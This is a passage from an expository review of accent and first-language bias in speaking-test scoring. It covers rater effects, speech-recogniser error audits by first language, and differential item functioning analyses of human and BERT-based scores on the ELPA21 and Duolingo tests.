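This analysis cannot detect a penalty that all the raters apply. Suppose Anna deducts 0.5 points from every Korean speaker and Ben deducts 0.1. The marks can show only that Anna is 0.4 points harsher on Koreans than Ben is, relative to how they mark everyone else. The marks would be the same if Anna deducted 0.4, Ben deducted nothing and the Korean speakers were 0.1 points weaker, or if Anna deducted nothing, Ben added 0.4 and the Korean speakers were 0.5 points weaker. If every rater deducts $b$ from Korean speakers, $\theta_n$ becomes $\theta_n - b$ in the equation for each of those speakers, and the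 software reports this lower value as the speaker's ability.

In *Rater effects*, Eckes (2017) lists many-facet Rasch analysis among the methods with an internal frame of reference, which compare raters with one another. Methods with an external frame compare raters with a separate standard, such as marks that a panel of experts has agreed on.

The results of Winke and colleagues are therefore relative too. Learners of Spanish may have been too generous to Spanish speakers, or the other raters may have been too harsh.

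### Leniency or better understanding

Szocs notes in *A neural and behavioural analysis of speaking test rater assessment* (2022) that the IELTS and TOEFL rubrics relate pronunciation to the listener's effort. An examiner who has taught in Seoul for ten years may follow a Korean speaker with little effort and so give a high mark in good faith. Carey and Mannell explain this with the perceptual magnet effect, in which listeners store typical examples of each speech sound and hear similar sounds as closer to those examples than they are. Long exposure to Korean-accented English could change the stored examples, so that a Korean speaker's vowels no longer stand out.

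One can argue that an examiner who knows a speaker's accent well gives a biased mark, because a university wants to know whether its lecturers and students will understand the applicant, and most of them don't know the accent that well. But an unfamiliar examiner's mark can also be considered biased, since the speaker loses points for the examiner's inexperience. An examiner who has heard only a few accents also poorly represents the many listeners who learned English as a second language. Which examiner is more suitable depends on whom the test-taker will need to talk to, and the test provider has to specify that. In either case, the score shouldn't depend on which examiner happens to be available.

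An experiment could at least separate better understanding from leniency by asking raters to write down the words they hear as well as mark the speaker. If raters familiar with the accent catch more words than other raters, they understand more. If they catch the same words but still give higher marks, they are being lenient.

*CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026) collected ratings of natural and computer-generated speech in ten regional accents of English, including Scottish and South African. The 25 listeners used a five-point scale to rate how natural each sample sounded and how closely its speaker and accent matched those of a reference recording.

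| Rating | Natural speech: same accent as listener | Natural speech: different accent | p | All samples: same accent | All samples: different accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 4.15 | 4.03 | 0.160 | 3.62 | 3.49 |
| Speaker similarity | 4.86 | 4.74 | 0.011 | 4.12 | 4.00 |
| Accent similarity | 4.83 | 4.65 | < 0.001 | 4.24 | 3.96 |

(For all samples together, every difference had a p-value below 0.001.)

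For natural speech, listeners gave significantly higher similarity ratings to speakers who shared their accent, but not significantly higher naturalness ratings. Huang and colleagues suggest that listeners may be more generous towards a familiar accent, and that judgements of naturalness are fairly robust for real human speech.

Both conclusions are doubtful. In the natural recordings, the sample and the reference came from the same speaker, so 5 was the correct answer to both similarity questions. Listeners who shared the speaker's accent gave ratings closer to 5, which may mean that they judged more accurately rather than more leniently. The difference in naturalness ratings was 0.12 points for natural speech and 0.13 for all samples. The second difference is statistically significant because it is based on about 25 times as many samples. There are too few natural recordings to rule out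 a preference of that size.

The study is also only loosely comparable to a speaking test. The listeners did not rate proficiency, and 19 of the 25 were American, so "same accent" mostly meant Americans listening to Americans.

### Listeners who expect a foreign speaker

Familiarity can change how well listeners understand a recording, and expectations can change their judgement even when the speaker has no foreign accent. Kang and Rubin (2009), in *Reverse Linguistic Stereotyping*, played 158 listeners two four-minute parts of a lecture about galaxies, both recorded by the same man from Michigan. The listeners saw a photograph of a white man presented as an American teaching assistant during one part, and a photograph of an East Asian man presented as Chinese during the other. Between the two parts they heard a lecture by a speaker with a real East Asian accent, and most either took the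 first and last voices for different people or weren't sure.

Kang and Rubin measured each listener's tendency to stereotype by how much higher they rated the supposed American on status and on friendliness. For the supposed Chinese lecturer, this tendency accounted for 11% of the variation in comprehension, 12% in ratings of his teaching and 9% in ratings of his accent. The comprehension test had listeners fill in 52 missing words in a transcript. Adding the listeners' backgrounds, such as whether English was their first language and how much they had taught it, raised the figures to between 18% and 23%. None of these factors significantly predicted responses to the supposed American.

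The percentages measure how much listeners differed from one another, not the average penalty for a Chinese face. For an average effect, Kang and Rubin cite earlier experiments in which American students understood about 12% less when they believed an American speaker was a foreign teaching assistant. The stereotyping measure also overlaps with the outcomes, because a listener who simply disliked the "Chinese" part of the lecture would rate the man lower on everything.

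The lower comprehension is the most troubling result for speaking tests, because a rater who expects not to understand may actually understand less, and then sincerely report that the speaker was hard to follow. However, none of Kang and Rubin's listeners had experience of rating standardised tests, and a rater who works from audio sees no photograph and would have to guess the speaker's background from the voice. Teachers may also be susceptible. In *Testing the malleability of teachers' judgments of second language speech*, researchers induced a negative bias in teachers before they rated learners. Teachers who were native speakers of the language gave lower scores for accent, comprehensibility and the accuracy of vowels and consonants, but non-native teachers did not.

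### What training and monitoring can fix

Test providers can reply that they don't use untrained listeners. They train and certify their raters, divide each test taker's answers among several raters, and check the raters' work.

There is good evidence that training helps. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019), raters' backgrounds and attitudes accounted for about 20% of the variation in the scores that 82 untrained raters gave TOEFL answers. A short online course greatly reduced this influence, at least in the short run. However, the researchers tested the course on the harshest and most lenient raters, and extreme raters tend to become more typical on a second attempt even without training. In *How Do Raters From India Perform in Scoring the TOEFL iBT*, Xi and Mollaun (2009) gave 26 raters in India much the same training as raters in North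 America receive. The raters in India then did as well as ETS's US-based raters at scoring both Indian and other test-takers. Extra training on Indian speakers made the raters' scores for those speakers more consistent. The home advantage that Carey and Mannell saw at the Indian centre is therefore not inevitable.

But in research that Eckes reviews, raters still differed markedly in severity after training, and in one group the differences lasted three years. Language background also doesn't reliably predict how someone will rate. Caban (2003), in *Rater Group Bias in the Speaking Assessment*, compared the marks that 83 raters, including L1 speakers of English and Japanese, gave four Japanese speakers, and could not trace the variation to language background or teacher training.

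Using several raters reduces the biases that vary from one rater to another. Suppose raters deduct an average of 0.2 points for some accent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between raters. If six different raters each mark one of a speaker's answers, the standard deviation of the speaker's average deduction falls to 0.3/√6, or 0.12. The average deduction across speakers remains 0.2 however many raters take part.

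Monitoring can detect an accent penalty that all the raters share only if it compares their scores with a standard from outside the group. Providers can mix in answers that experts have already marked and check whether raters reproduce those marks, but biased raters will pass this check if the experts have the same prejudice.

A provider may also change most of its raters at once. In a 2025 petition, American TOEFL raters said that ETS had moved the scoring of the speaking section almost entirely to India (The PIE News, *US-based TOEFL scorers "shut out" of ETS shifts, petition claims*, 2025). ETS confirmed that it had expanded scoring beyond the United States and said that all raters go through the same training, qualification and monitoring. Xi and Mollaun's results give some reason to think that such a change need not make scores less fair. But if the new raters all judged some accent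 differently from the old ones, measuring their agreement with one another would not reveal it.

### Errors that the raters share

Training a scorer on thousands of marks doesn't remove the shared deduction of 0.2 points either. Statistical corrections for rating error also leave it in place, because they rely on disagreements between raters. A penalty that all the raters apply becomes part of the speaker's "true score".

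A scorer that has learned the deduction matches the human marks for these speakers, so its machine-human gap is about zero. If a scorer instead gave them the scores they deserve, it would rate them 0.2 points higher than the raters do, and an auditor who trusts the raters would conclude that it favours the accent. Whenever human marks are the only standard, a scorer that copies the raters' prejudice will look fairer than one that corrects it. Human votes can mislead the developer of an LLM judge in the same way.

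## Audits of speech recognition by first language

Even if the human marks are fair, a scorer can treat accents unequally, because most scorers depend on a transcript and recognisers make more mistakes with some accents than with others. Auditors compare the recogniser's transcript with a reference, usually a human transcript or the text that the speaker read aloud. The standard measure is the word error rate:

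$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added and $N$ the number of words spoken. Such an audit is cheap because it needs no test scores, but for the same reason a high error rate doesn't show that anyone got the wrong score.

### How an accent can change a transcript

A recogniser chooses each word based on how well it fits the sound and how likely it is in context. Developers train it on transcribed recordings, but accurate transcripts of accented speech are harder and more expensive to obtain, as McGuire (2025) notes in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*. If a speaker's "r" resembles the "l" in most of the training recordings, the recogniser may pick the wrong word.

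Speech recognition also makes errors on people who aren't language learners. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition*, studied 13 men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most errors replaced a word, often a verb or name, with a similar-sounding one, usually losing the meaning.

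Here is an invented answer of 20 words, with the output of two imaginary recognisers.

| | Transcript |
|---|---|
| Spoken | the government should provide cheaper housing because um young people can't can't afford the rent and they lives with parents |
| Recogniser A | the government should provide cheaper house in because um young people can't can't afford the land and they lives with parents |
| Recogniser B | the government should provide cheaper housing because young people can't afford the rent and they live with their parents |

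Because of the accent, Recogniser A makes three transcription errors ("house" for "housing", an added "in", and "land" for "rent"), an error rate of 15%. A vocabulary feature then omits two words that the speaker used correctly, and a grammar feature counts a mistake in "cheaper house in because" that the speaker did not make.

Recogniser B tidies the answer by dropping the "um" and the repeated "can't", correcting "lives" and adding "their". These changes count as four errors, or 20%, even though they make the answer look better than it was. Many auditors remove "um" before counting, which leaves both recognisers with three errors in 19 words. Two transcripts can therefore have the same error rate even if one harms the speaker and the other makes them look better.

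An accent can also lower a score when every word in the transcript is right. A recogniser's confidence is the probability it assigns to the words it has chosen, and Kwako (2023), in *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment*, names average confidence as one of SpeechRater's most predictive features. Suppose a recogniser correctly transcribes "rent" for two speakers, with a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.70 for the other. A scorer that treats confidence as a sign of good pronunciation will mark the second speaker down. If speech is supposed to be scored on intelligibility, that is a bias unless people also find the second speaker harder to understand. An audit of word errors can't detect this bias, so an auditor would have to compare the recogniser's confidence for speakers whom human listeners understand equally well.

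Transcription errors can affect human judges too. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 American viewers short talks with artificial American or Indian accents. With error-filled subtitles, the average speaker rating fell from 3.88 to 3.43 out of 5 for the American accent and from 3.98 to 3.48 for the Indian one. The drop was about the same for both accents, so speakers whose accents cause more transcription errors would lose more overall. These results are for human viewers and may not apply to automated scorers.

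### Amazon's recogniser and American school pupils

Kwako's dissertation has the most relevant audit, because it used answers from a real speaking test and took ability into account. A group of seven American state education agencies uses the test, ELPA21, for pupils learning English. Kwako sampled 1,000 pupils with ten first languages, 50 per language from grades 2–3 and 50 from grades 9–12. Each pupil had answered a short question and a medium-length one. Kwako compared Amazon's late-2022 transcripts of these answers with manual transcripts.

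The manual transcripts kept grammatical mistakes such as "a apple", but gave the intended word when a pupil mispronounced it and the context made it clear. If "clothing" sounded like "closing", the correct transcript was "clothing". Kwako removed hesitations such as "um" and adjusted the error rates for each pupil's overall English proficiency, so that a group's speech would not seem hard to recognise merely because its members knew less English.

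In grades 9–12, the overall error rate was 16.5%. The rate was significantly higher for Vietnamese speakers, at 26.3%, and significantly lower for Arabic speakers, at 9.1%. In grades 2–3, the overall rate was 20.5%, and no first language differed significantly from it. That is weak evidence of equal treatment, since the estimates for the ten languages ranged from 16.0% to 27.1%. With 50 pupils per group, most had a margin of error of around five percentage points.

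The Vietnamese result is more robust than the Arabic one. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's recognisers all did worse with the older Vietnamese speakers, with error rates 1.4 to 1.6 times their overall rates. The Arabic advantage was statistically significant only for Amazon, and it disappeared when Kwako repeated the analysis on a public collection of recordings by adults. Earlier research had found lower accuracy for speakers of tonal languages, but tone can't be the whole explanation, because Mandarin is tonal and its speakers did not differ significantly from the average.

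Kwako adjusts for overall proficiency, which includes reading and writing, so two pupils with the same proficiency may still differ in how clearly they speak. If human listeners also had more trouble understanding the Vietnamese speakers, part of the difference would reflect the speaking ability the test is meant to measure.

### Recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Newer recognisers make fewer errors on clear recordings, but large differences between first languages remain. McGuire tested five of them on 100 sentences of common words, read aloud by four Americans and by four speakers of each of six languages. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026), Sayed, Singh and colleagues tested two NVIDIA models on about 600 recordings per language.

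| First language | Whisper large-v3 | AssemblyAI Universal-2 | NVIDIA CTC | NVIDIA transducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 12.4% | 12.1% | 18.1% | 16.2% |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 5.4% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Spanish | 4.6% | 4.6% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| Korean | 3.3% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| US English | 0.7% | 0.7% | – | – |

(The NVIDIA figures are word error rates. McGuire reports match error rates, which add the inserted words to the denominator and so come out slightly lower.)

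The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because both audits used the same 24 learners, from a collection called L2-ARCTIC. Kwako also used this collection to check the Arabic result. With four people per language, one unusual speaker can shift a group's average a lot. Across McGuire's five recognisers, the two Vietnamese men had an average error rate of 18.1% and the two Vietnamese women 10.5%. Neither audit adjusted for English ability. Still, recognisers had unusual trouble with two separate groups of Vietnamese speakers, those in L2-ARCTIC and those in Kwako's schools.

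Some recent audits find no general disadvantage for people who learned English as a second language. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran three recognisers on Fair-speech, a collection of spoken commands from 593 people. Error rates for most first-language groups did not differ significantly from the average, and several non-native groups did better than average. When Herron and colleagues divided the native English speakers by ethnicity, all three recognisers did worst with Black speakers. This had raised the error rate for native speakers as a whole, so that group is not a neutral baseline for an audit.

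Small samples are another reason for conflicting results. Herron and colleagues calculate that an audit needs about 35 speakers per group to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points, if speakers within a group typically vary by 15 points. Recording more sentences from the same few people helps only a little.

Broad categories such as "multilingual" can also hide differences between language groups. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) reports no significant overall difference between monolingual and multilingual speakers in Britain, but Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0 did worse with Somali speakers. A third recogniser, NeMo, performed consistently across languages. A scorer's bias may therefore change when its developer replaces the recogniser.

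A lower average error rate does not guarantee a smaller gap between groups. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained Dutch recognisers on native speech, with and without altered copies of the recordings. In conversations with a machine, adding the copies reduced the error rate from 38.6% to 26.4% for native teenagers, the group with the fewest errors, but only from 59.4% to 54.4% for non-native adults. The gap between these two groups grew from 21 to 28 percentage points.

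### Do the errors reach the scores?

Kwako concluded that they did not, at least in the school data. A BERT-based text grader, trained on the Amazon transcripts to predict human scores, gave each language group about the same scores as the raters did, including Vietnamese speakers, despite their poor transcripts.

This is good evidence against a large average penalty from that grader, but Kwako's phrase "ruled out" is too strong. The audit of transcripts left out the longest question, where score differences between language groups were largest. The grader was also trained on Amazon's transcripts, including their errors. If garbled transcripts of Vietnamese speakers' answers often had good marks in the training data, the grader could have learned not to penalize the garbling, whereas a grader trained on clean transcripts might penalize it. Average scores can also be equal across groups when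 the grader is less accurate for some of them. Kwako could have tested for a penalty directly by running the grader on both the manual and the automatic transcripts of the same answers.

The result also doesn't extend to a scorer such as SpeechRater, which uses sound and recogniser confidence as well as words. The pandemic provided a natural experiment on SpeechRater, though with masks instead of accents. *Do face masks introduce bias in speech technologies?* (2020) compared 297 people who took an English test in Hong Kong in surgical masks with 300 who had taken it there a few months earlier without them. The two groups had similar mixes of first languages.

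Of 88 acoustic features, 38 differed significantly between speech with and without masks, and software using the features was right 78% of the time about whether a speaker wore one. Masked speakers also paused slightly more often. Yet the average machine score was 2.80 with masks and 2.79 without, and the average human mark was 2.97 with and 2.95 without. Among answers with the same human mark, masks made no significant difference to the machine's error.

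Software can therefore detect a property of a recording without that property affecting the score. The study can't show whether recognition errors would affect scores, because it found no difference in recognition. The word error rate was 27.7% with masks and 29.6% without, but Herron and colleagues estimate that the comparison, which used only 55 answers, could not detect a difference of less than about 11 points. Error rates between pairs of human transcribers ranged from 19.7% to 27.6%, so a recogniser's error rate on spontaneous learner speech partly reflects uncertainty about what the speaker said.

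A null result can rule out only effects larger than its margin of error. For the masks, that margin is about 0.1 standard deviations, based on a rough calculation from the number of scored answers and the machine's correlation with human marks. A penalty of 0.2 would probably have shown up, but one of 0.05 could easily have gone unnoticed. Even a precise null result for masks would be weak evidence about accents, which can change one English sound into another.

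### Transcripts that flatter the speaker

Cai and colleagues showed that Whisper, like the imaginary Recogniser B, often drops hesitations and corrects some of the speaker's mistakes. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) attributes the hesitations missing from many recognisers' transcripts to their training data, which is mostly edited, fluent speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) distinguishes this "intended" style of transcription from a verbatim one, which keeps everything the speaker said.

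Tidied transcripts suit subtitles but not language tests. *Adapting an ASR Foundation Model for Spoken Language Assessment* (2023) describes this tidying in Whisper's transcripts of candidates for Linguaskill, an English test from Cambridge, and calls it unfavourable for assessment. According to research cited in *Beyond WER* (2026), Whisper gets only 56% of disfluent words right, and learners use fillers such as "um" at more than twice the rate of native speakers. Most commercial recognisers that McGuire tested have a setting that keeps fillers. Whisper doesn't, and McGuire warns that prompting it to include them often makes it invent words.

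Speech recognisers that tidy their transcripts can hide evidence of both accent and ability. Suppose a Vietnamese speaker says "she live in Hanoi". The speaker may not know that the verb needs an "s", or may know it but not pronounce the final sound. If the recogniser outputs "lives", neither problem appears in the text to be graded. The correction prevents an accent penalty for a speaker who knows the grammar, but it gives undeserved credit to a speaker who doesn't. Groups that hesitate more and make more mistakes have more to gain from tidying, so it could narrow the score gap between language groups without making the test a better measure of English.

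Audits based on reading aloud can't reveal whether a recogniser replaces learners' mistakes with standard English. The sentences in L2-ARCTIC are in standard English, so a recogniser that predicts the standard word from context will usually be right. In a speaking test, the same prediction may erase a mistake that the test should count. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) therefore recommends keeping learners' comprehensible non-standard forms in the reference transcripts. It also cites earlier work that measures how many learner errors a recogniser preserves separately from its word accuracy. An auditor of a speaking test needs both measures for each first language.

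## Comparisons of test-takers matched on ability

An audit of transcripts can't show whether equally able people get equal scores. Loukina and colleagues checked this by matching people on the human marks for the same answers, but that method hides any prejudice that the raters share. When a test covers several skills, an auditor can instead match pupils on reading, listening and writing, where nobody hears their accents, and then check whether matched pupils get equal marks for speaking.

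### How to calculate differential item functioning

Test researchers call a question or task an item. An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if equally able people from different groups perform differently on it.

Suppose 400 Spanish-speaking pupils and 100 Vietnamese-speaking pupils do the same speaking task. An auditor first sorts them all into ability bands using a matching variable, here their combined score in reading, listening and writing.

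| Ability band | Spanish speakers | Average mark | Vietnamese speakers | Average mark | Difference | Weight | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 2.0 | 20 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Middle | 120 | 3.0 | 30 | 2.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| High | 80 | 4.0 | 50 | 3.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| All | 400 | 2.70 | 100 | 3.05 | | 1.0 | −0.25 |

Within each band, the auditor subtracts the Spanish speakers' average mark from the Vietnamese speakers' average. The auditor then weights each difference by the proportion of all Vietnamese speakers who fall in that band, because the aim is to compare their marks with those of equally able Spanish speakers. The weighted differences add up to −0.25 points. The auditor divides this sum by the standard deviation of the marks so that tasks with different scales are comparable. If the standard deviation is 1.25, the result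 is −0.20.

Vietnamese speakers have a raw average 0.35 points higher than Spanish speakers because half of the Vietnamese speakers are in the top ability band. Within every band, however, they score lower than Spanish speakers.

As a formula, the calculation is

$$z = \frac{1}{s}\sum_j \frac{N_{Fj}}{N_F}\left(\bar u_{Fj} - \bar u_{Rj}\right)$$

where $F$ is the group under study (the focal group), $R$ the group that serves as a baseline (the reference group), $j$ the band, $N$ a number of pupils, $\bar u$ an average mark and $s$ the standard deviation.

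*Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual thresholds, which class DIF in either direction as weak below 0.17, moderate from 0.17 up to 0.25, and strong at 0.25 or above. The −0.20 in the example would count as moderate. NCES, the American government's education statistics agency, labels these categories AA, BB and CC. A committee of test developers and subject specialists reviews every CC item and decides whether the difference is due to bias.

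Test providers have applied this method less to speaking than to multiple-choice questions. Dorans and Schmitt (1991), in *Constructed Response and Differential Item Functioning*, discussed what it needs when people compose their own answers, including a suitable matching variable. Moses (2013), in *Constructed-Response (CR) Differential Item Functioning (DIF) Evaluations*, reported that most testing programmes with such tasks did not routinely check them for DIF. ETS staff said one reason was uncertainty about which matching variable to use. This uncertainty was reasonable, since Moses, Liu and colleagues, in *Constructed-Response DIF Evaluations for Mixed-Format Tests*, tried 14 matching variables on three tests and concluded that the choice might affect the results for some tests more than for others.

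### Fifteen thousand American pupils

Kwako and colleagues used data from ELPA21, the American school test that also provided the recordings for Kwako's audit of Amazon's recogniser. Their sample had 15,000 pupils, 8,377 in grades 2–3 and 6,623 in grades 9–12, with ten first languages. The reference group was the pupils with Spanish as their first language, about half the sample.

Each pupil did a short, a medium and a long speaking task, and trained raters gave each answer a single whole-number mark. For each task, the researchers trained a BERT model on half of the pupils to predict that mark from Amazon's transcript. They combined the answers to all the listening, reading and writing questions into one estimate of ability and used it to divide the pupils into ten bands.

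Kwako and colleagues summarised the results by averaging the size of the DIF between Spanish speakers and each of the nine other language groups, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. This prevents one group's advantage from cancelling another's disadvantage, but it also means that chance differences don't cancel. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that a test with no DIF would still average about 0.03 to 0.05.

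In grades 9–12, the human marks had an average DIF of 0.196, which is moderate and well above what chance would produce. In grades 2–3 it was weak, at about 0.11. BERT reproduced the differences in the raters' marks almost exactly and enlarged them very slightly for the older pupils, for whom the average DIF of its scores was 0.025 higher (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.039). The human and BERT results did not differ significantly for any single language group, so it is unclear from the data which groups the increase affected.

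Part of the 0.025 may arise because DIF is the gap in points divided by the standard deviation. Random rating errors widen the spread of human marks, which makes the DIF smaller. On the older pupils' long task, two raters' marks correlated at 0.84. Removing that much noise, while leaving the gap in points unchanged, would raise a DIF from 0.25 to 0.27. Automated scores with less random error could therefore show slightly more DIF than human marks without putting any group at a greater disadvantage.

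BERT's largest increase in DIF, 0.032, was on the same long task, where it also did best against the human benchmark. Its correlation with the raters' marks was 0.885, higher than the correlation between two raters. Kwako remarks in the dissertation that one might have expected a grader at least as accurate as the human raters to show no more DIF than they do.

### Longer tasks and older pupils

The differences between language groups were larger on longer tasks, especially among older pupils. In grades 9–12, answers averaged 8 seconds on the short task, 15 on the medium one and 35 on the long one.

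| Increase in DIF (human marks) | Grades 2–3 | Grades 9–12 |
|---|---|---|
| From short to medium task | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| From short to long task | 0.053 | 0.184 |
| From medium to long task | 0.006 (n.s.) | 0.097 |

The two age groups had similar DIF on the short task, but on the long task DIF was 0.145 higher for the older pupils. BERT's scores showed the same patterns, with no significant increase in the length or age effect.

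One likely reason is that a short answer leaves little room for differences. A pupil who only has to produce a phrase can't show much range of vocabulary or grammar, and the short task for grades 2–3 had only three possible marks. The topics may also matter, since the long tasks concerned science and the older pupils' medium task involved some quantitative reasoning. Pupils who had studied these subjects elsewhere may have found those tasks easier. However, Kwako notes that the younger pupils' medium task had neither kind of content and still showed some DIF.

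The length effect also helps to explain an earlier null result. A pilot study by Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022), *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, found no significant DIF by home language in either BERT's scores or human marks. It used a single task for grades 2–3, on which the median answer lasted under five seconds and 77% of answers got the top mark. Even so, the difference in difficulty between Vietnamese and Spanish speakers was close to significant, with a p-value of 0.0025 against a corrected threshold of 0.0018. The pilot also left out 642 recordings, about 6% of the total, for which Google's recogniser returned nothing. Some were silent, but in others a child had whispered. If the recogniser fails more often for some language groups, leaving out these recordings hides some of the bias.

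### Which groups did better or worse

In grades 2–3, speakers of Marshallese and of Mayan languages had moderately to much lower speaking scores than Spanish speakers with the same results in the other skills. But in grades 9–12, speakers of nearly every other language scored higher in speaking than equally proficient Spanish speakers. These included the Vietnamese speakers, whose transcripts had the most errors.

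If raters simply disliked Spanish accents, we might expect younger Spanish speakers to suffer too, unless their accents were weaker. They may be, since a recently arrived teenager will often have a stronger accent than a seven-year-old who grew up in the United States. Kwako mentions the age at which pupils entered American schools as a possible cause of the differences, but not all states collect that information.

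The groups also represent accents poorly. To get enough pupils, Kwako and colleagues merged related languages under one name. The largest language in their "Hindi" group was Punjabi, and in grades 9–12 the "Persian" group was 44% Kurdish. The "Swahili" group included speakers of Nuer, Dinka and Wolof, which have different sounds. Averaging across such a group could hide a penalty for one accent.

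### Unfair marks or a different mix of skills

A high DIF may not indicate bias, because speaking ability doesn't always match ability in the other three skills. Two pupils can read equally well even if one has friends to practise English with and the other rarely speaks it outside class. Kwako cites research that attributes differences between Slavic and Mandarin speakers' spoken English partly to such opportunities for conversation, as well as to age and motivation. If one language group has fewer of these opportunities, its members will get lower speaking marks than their reading suggests, and those marks may be correct.

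The problem may also lie in the other parts of the test. Weaker pupils can guess some answers in a reading test but not in a speaking test. A pupil's first language may also help more with reading than with speaking. Kwako cites evidence that learners do better on vocabulary tests when more of the words resemble words in their own language. English and Spanish share many words of Latin origin, particularly in academic texts. Older Spanish speakers might therefore read English at a higher level than they speak it. They would then be in the same ability band as pupils with other first languages who speak English better, and would look underscored in speaking even if every speaking mark was right. Nobody has tested this explanation on the ELPA21 data.

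Noise in the matching variable can also make weaker groups look as if they were scored too low, and so can differences in ability within a band. These effects could explain some of the result for young speakers of Mayan languages, whose ability in the other skills averaged 0.74 points below the Spanish speakers' (the standard deviation was about 0.9). But they can't explain the result for young Marshallese speakers, who were only 0.08 points behind.

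### Evidence from a grader without sound

BERT's scores can help test for rater prejudice because BERT received only the transcripts. If raters had deducted half a point from Spanish speakers purely for their accent, Spanish speakers' transcripts would have lower marks in the training data than similar transcripts from other pupils. A grader that couldn't tell which transcripts came from Spanish speakers would give similar transcripts from both groups a score in between. The gap between the groups would then be smaller in the grader's scores than in the raters' marks, but in BERT's scores it was slightly larger.

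Kwako concludes that unconscious bias among the raters is probably not the main cause of the DIF. The argument is good, provided that BERT couldn't infer a pupil's first language from the words. Kwako tested this by training BERT to predict first language from the transcripts. It predicted Spanish for nearly every pupil, and was right about half the time because about half the pupils had Spanish as their first language.

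That test was not very sensitive. When half of the pupils belong to one group, a model can do fairly well by always choosing that group, and it may learn to do so even if the text contains weaker clues. A simple classifier that used only single words and word pairs correctly identified the first language of 54.9% of the older pupils from their long answers, compared with 52.5% for BERT. It also correctly identified more pupils from the smaller groups. The transcripts therefore contained some information about first language, although apparently not much.

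Raters might also have reacted to wording that tends to go with an accent. In Kwako's example, Spanish speakers might tend to say "she put on her shoes" where Mandarin speakers say "she was putting on her shoes". If raters marked one phrasing down because they associated it with certain speakers, BERT would learn to do the same. A large penalty for sound alone remains unlikely. But the ELPA21 rubrics emphasise what pupils say over how they pronounce it, so we can infer little from this result about tests that score pronunciation directly.

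### Two attempts to remove the differences

In the dissertation, Kwako also tried to reduce the DIF in BERT's scores with two methods. The adversarial method changes how the grader learns. Training normally reduces a single quantity, the error in predicting the human mark. Kwako added two further predictions, of the pupil's gender and first language, and subtracted their errors:

$$L = L_{\text{score}} - \lambda_g L_{\text{gender}} - \lambda_l L_{\text{L1}}$$

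Training minimises $L$, so it favours a grader that predicts marks well but gender and first language badly. The two $\lambda$ values set how much weight is given to predicting gender and first language badly. The aim is to remove only the information that identifies a group and keep everything else that helps with scoring.

The method did not significantly change the DIF. Kwako's explanation is that BERT had hardly any information about first language for the method to remove. If so, an adversarial method can't help when the groups' answers differ in qualities the test is supposed to measure, such as vocabulary.

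Shrinkage, the second method, leaves the grader alone and adjusts its scores. It averages each score with the one that the pupil's reading, listening and writing would predict:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (1-w)\times\text{BERT score} + w\times\text{expected score}$$

A pupil who reads well but struggles to speak might have a BERT score of 2 and an expected score of 4. If $w$ is 0.5, the adjusted score is 3. The same adjustment would lower the score of a talkative pupil who reads badly.

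Kwako tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each increase reduced the DIF for every language group and for gender, and at a weight of 1 the DIF disappeared. But at that weight the "speaking" score no longer depended on anything the pupil had said. The DIF had to fall, because it measures how far speaking scores depart from what the other skills predict, and shrinkage removes that departure. A speaking test exists partly to find pupils whose speaking is better or worse than their reading, so a test provider that aimed for zero DIF would make its test less useful.

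Kwako recommends neither method for general use while the cause of the DIF is unknown. If further research showed that a task disadvantaged Spanish speakers because it tested quantitative reasoning, shrinking the scores on that task would be justified. If the scores instead reflected real differences in speaking, shrinking them would make them less accurate.

### Duolingo's pronunciation scorer

Cai and colleagues matched test-takers on human ratings to test their new pronunciation scorer for the Duolingo English Test. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with those ratings. The speech samples came from 1,312 test-takers and lasted about 30 seconds each.

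This scorer works from sound, so accent can affect it directly. To look for group differences, the researchers used differential feature functioning, as Loukina and colleagues had done to screen their 77 features. They cite Zhang, Dorans and colleagues (2017), in *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring*, for the method, which uses a regression instead of ability bands:

$$F = b_0 + b_1 G + b_2\theta + \varepsilon$$

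Here $F$ is the automated pronunciation score, $\theta$ is the human pronunciation rating, and $G$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The error term $\varepsilon$ is the part of $F$ that $\theta$ and $G$ leave unexplained. Scores and ratings are in standard deviations, so a $b_1$ of −0.1 means group members score a tenth of a standard deviation below other people with the same human rating. Cai and colleagues ran the regression separately for gender, computer operating system and each language family.

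Matching on pronunciation ratings avoids the main weakness of the ELPA21 comparison, because a group with poorer pronunciation also has lower values of $\theta$. But this matching can't reveal a prejudice that the raters share, and two contractors rated 88% of the samples.

The regressions showed almost no difference between men and women. They showed lower scores for Windows users than for Mac users, and lower scores for speakers of languages in two families. Cai and colleagues discuss only one of these families, Indo-Aryan, which includes Hindi, Urdu and Bengali.

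### Recording quality and the Windows gap

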